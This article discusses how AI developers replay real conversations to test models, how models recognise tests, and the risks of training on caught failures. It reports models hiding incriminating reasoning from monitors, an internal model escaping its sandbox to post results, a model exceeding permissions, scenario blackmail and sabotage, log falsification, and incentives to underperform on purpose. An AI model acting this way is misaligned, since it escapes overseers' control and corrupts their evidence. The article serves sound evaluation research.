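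OpenAI now uses such replays in its release decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, the number of flags may have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

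### Replays outside OpenAI

Researchers without access to private records can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the errors were much larger for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks. They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. The judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured OpenAI's own models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

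Less is public about replay at other laboratories. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki about AI, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, replayed a week of its staff's coding prompts before letting staff use Claude Mythos Preview in its internal coding tools. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a related method at the British government's AI Security Institute, which summarises tasks its staff gave Claude's coding agent and runs them again in a test environment, partly to learn whether models can distinguish the tests from real use.

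### Models that recognise a test

That question matters because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of artificial tests, it will misbehave in 0.05% of them. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 4.75% of real conversations, which is 95 times the rate in tests.

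Those recognition rates are close to the measured ones. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified at least 98.9% of every group of artificial tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. The clues were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. A replay contains few such clues because a real person wrote the request for a real purpose.

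In this comparison's replays, GPT-5.2 answered in its own old conversations. In practice, a new model might recognise replays more easily by noticing that it didn't write the earlier replies. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.4's reasoning mentioned a test 2.7 times per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2's conversations and 2.2 times per 100,000 in real use. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of tests and doesn't always put it into words.

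A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues that found stated awareness had only a limited effect on behaviour. Awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. When Anthropic re-created a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5, two newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so the result is little evidence of what they would do in a real network.

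### Awareness that grew without practice on tests

The best-known evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. According to OpenAI's follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), this awareness causally influenced how often o3 misbehaved.

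The follow-up also traces where the awareness came from. During one stretch of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training rewarded ability at difficult tasks, included no alignment tests, and came before any safety training. The model never mentioned alignment tests during tests of ability. It also didn't get significantly better at telling real records from test records when asked, so training seems to have made it more inclined to mention alignment tests rather than better at spotting them.

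A small counterfactual test in the follow-up suggests what prompts the remarks. The researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold on a quiz would block its release. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. During training, awareness rose significantly in the first version, where the model had a reason to fail on purpose, but not in the second.

The researchers also tried to change the model's apparent belief about its setting by shifting its activations towards "test" or "real use". The results were mixed, and in some cases a shift in either direction stopped the misbehaviour. They concluded that this model probably does not divide situations into tests and real use. Much of its reasoning was about what would earn a reward or who might be checking, whatever the setting.

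This makes later improvements hard to interpret. In one scenario, the model is under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of the ability training and o3's release, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about rewards and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to leave that reasoning unstated.

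Models' awareness of being tested was still a problem a year later. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the news site Transformer quoted Apollo as saying that the model's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because the model recognised tests more often.

### The case for training on replayed failures

When a replay produces a bad reply, developers can also use the conversation as a training example. They can write a better reply to the same message, or reward the model for avoiding the fault. These failures are appealing as training material because they come from real use, including situations that no test designer had thought of.

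In 2026, OpenAI staff found that an internal model built to work alone for long periods kept looking for ways around its restrictions. In one case it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) so that it could post results publicly. OpenAI suspended access and built tests from the observed failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that improving the model on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But it gives no rates, and OpenAI added monitoring and user controls at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much the training contributed.

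### What the test loses

Once developers have trained a model on a set of failures, that set is no longer a fair test of the model. Likewise, résumés with swapped names stop being a fair test of a résumé screener once it has been trained on them. Until developers train on the failures, the model's score on them is independent evidence about all the conversations nobody has looked at.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured this loss at Anthropic. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training on thousands of similar scenarios in which the model behaved well cut this to 15%. When the example replies also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. But training on similar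 scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Training worked better with examples in which the user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these examples lowered the test score as much as 85 million tokens of lookalike scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on an automated audit.

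These scenarios were artificial. Replays of real conversations have fewer features that mark them as tests, so a model trained on them has fewer such cues to learn, though it could still learn the wording or topics of the particular conversations. In its follow-up to the Apollo study, OpenAI says it has become significantly more cautious about overfitting to its production evaluations since it first described them, but still thinks they are worth running.

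Another weakness of training on real failures is that developers can train only on the failures they catch. Suppose a model misbehaves 1,000 times a month, and a monitor catches 600 of these cases because the model's reasoning gives them away. Training then eliminates 90% of the cases the monitor can detect and none of the others. The monitor now catches 60 cases a month, a drop of 90%, but the model still misbehaves 460 times, a drop of only 54%. The training might also teach the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, just as consistency training might teach it to ignore a hint without making it more accurate. In that case, the measured drop would overstate the real one even more.

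### Telling a repair from recognition

Anthropic tries to keep its evidence independent by separating three kinds of data. In an April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that engineers turn a failure found in real use into a simple test, which they can run as often as they like while working on a fix. The training data come from a different source and don't imitate the test. Anthropic keeps audits and the monitoring of real use out of this process so that they can serve as the final check. For example, when staff found Mythos Preview exceeding its permissions during a pilot, Anthropic trained it in new environments that penalise such behaviour but don't copy the settings where it had occurred. Any later improvement in those settings would have to come from a more general change in the model. Anthropic acknowledges that the separation is incomplete, because what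 the monitoring finds still influences what engineers decide to fix.

For a model trained on replayed failures, the following held-out data would help to separate a real repair from recognition of the test.

| Held-out data | If the fault is repaired | If the model has learned the test's features |
|---|---|---|
| Later conversations with users who don't appear in the training data | Fault is rarer throughout | Fault is rarer only in conversations like the training ones |
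| The same fault in another setting, such as a coding task instead of a chat | Fault is rarer | Little change |
| Matched pairs, with and without signs of a test | Equally rare in both | Rare only where the signs appear |
| Similar requests in which the user has authorised the action | Model goes ahead | Model often refuses |

The developer should split the conversations into training and test sets by user and date, since one person may ask nearly the same thing many times. Some of the failures in the test set should come from complaints or human review, not from the monitor that selected the training examples, or the test will miss whatever the monitor misses. If engineers adjust the training after seeing the results, they need new held-out data for the next round.

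Measuring an improvement in a rare fault requires many held-out replies. Suppose a fault occurs 35 times in 100,000 replies, as calculator hacking did in GPT-5.4, and training halves the rate. In 100,000 held-out replies from each version of the model, we would expect 35 cases before training and 17 or 18 after, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. With 20,000 replies each, we would expect 7 cases before and 3 or 4 after, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.
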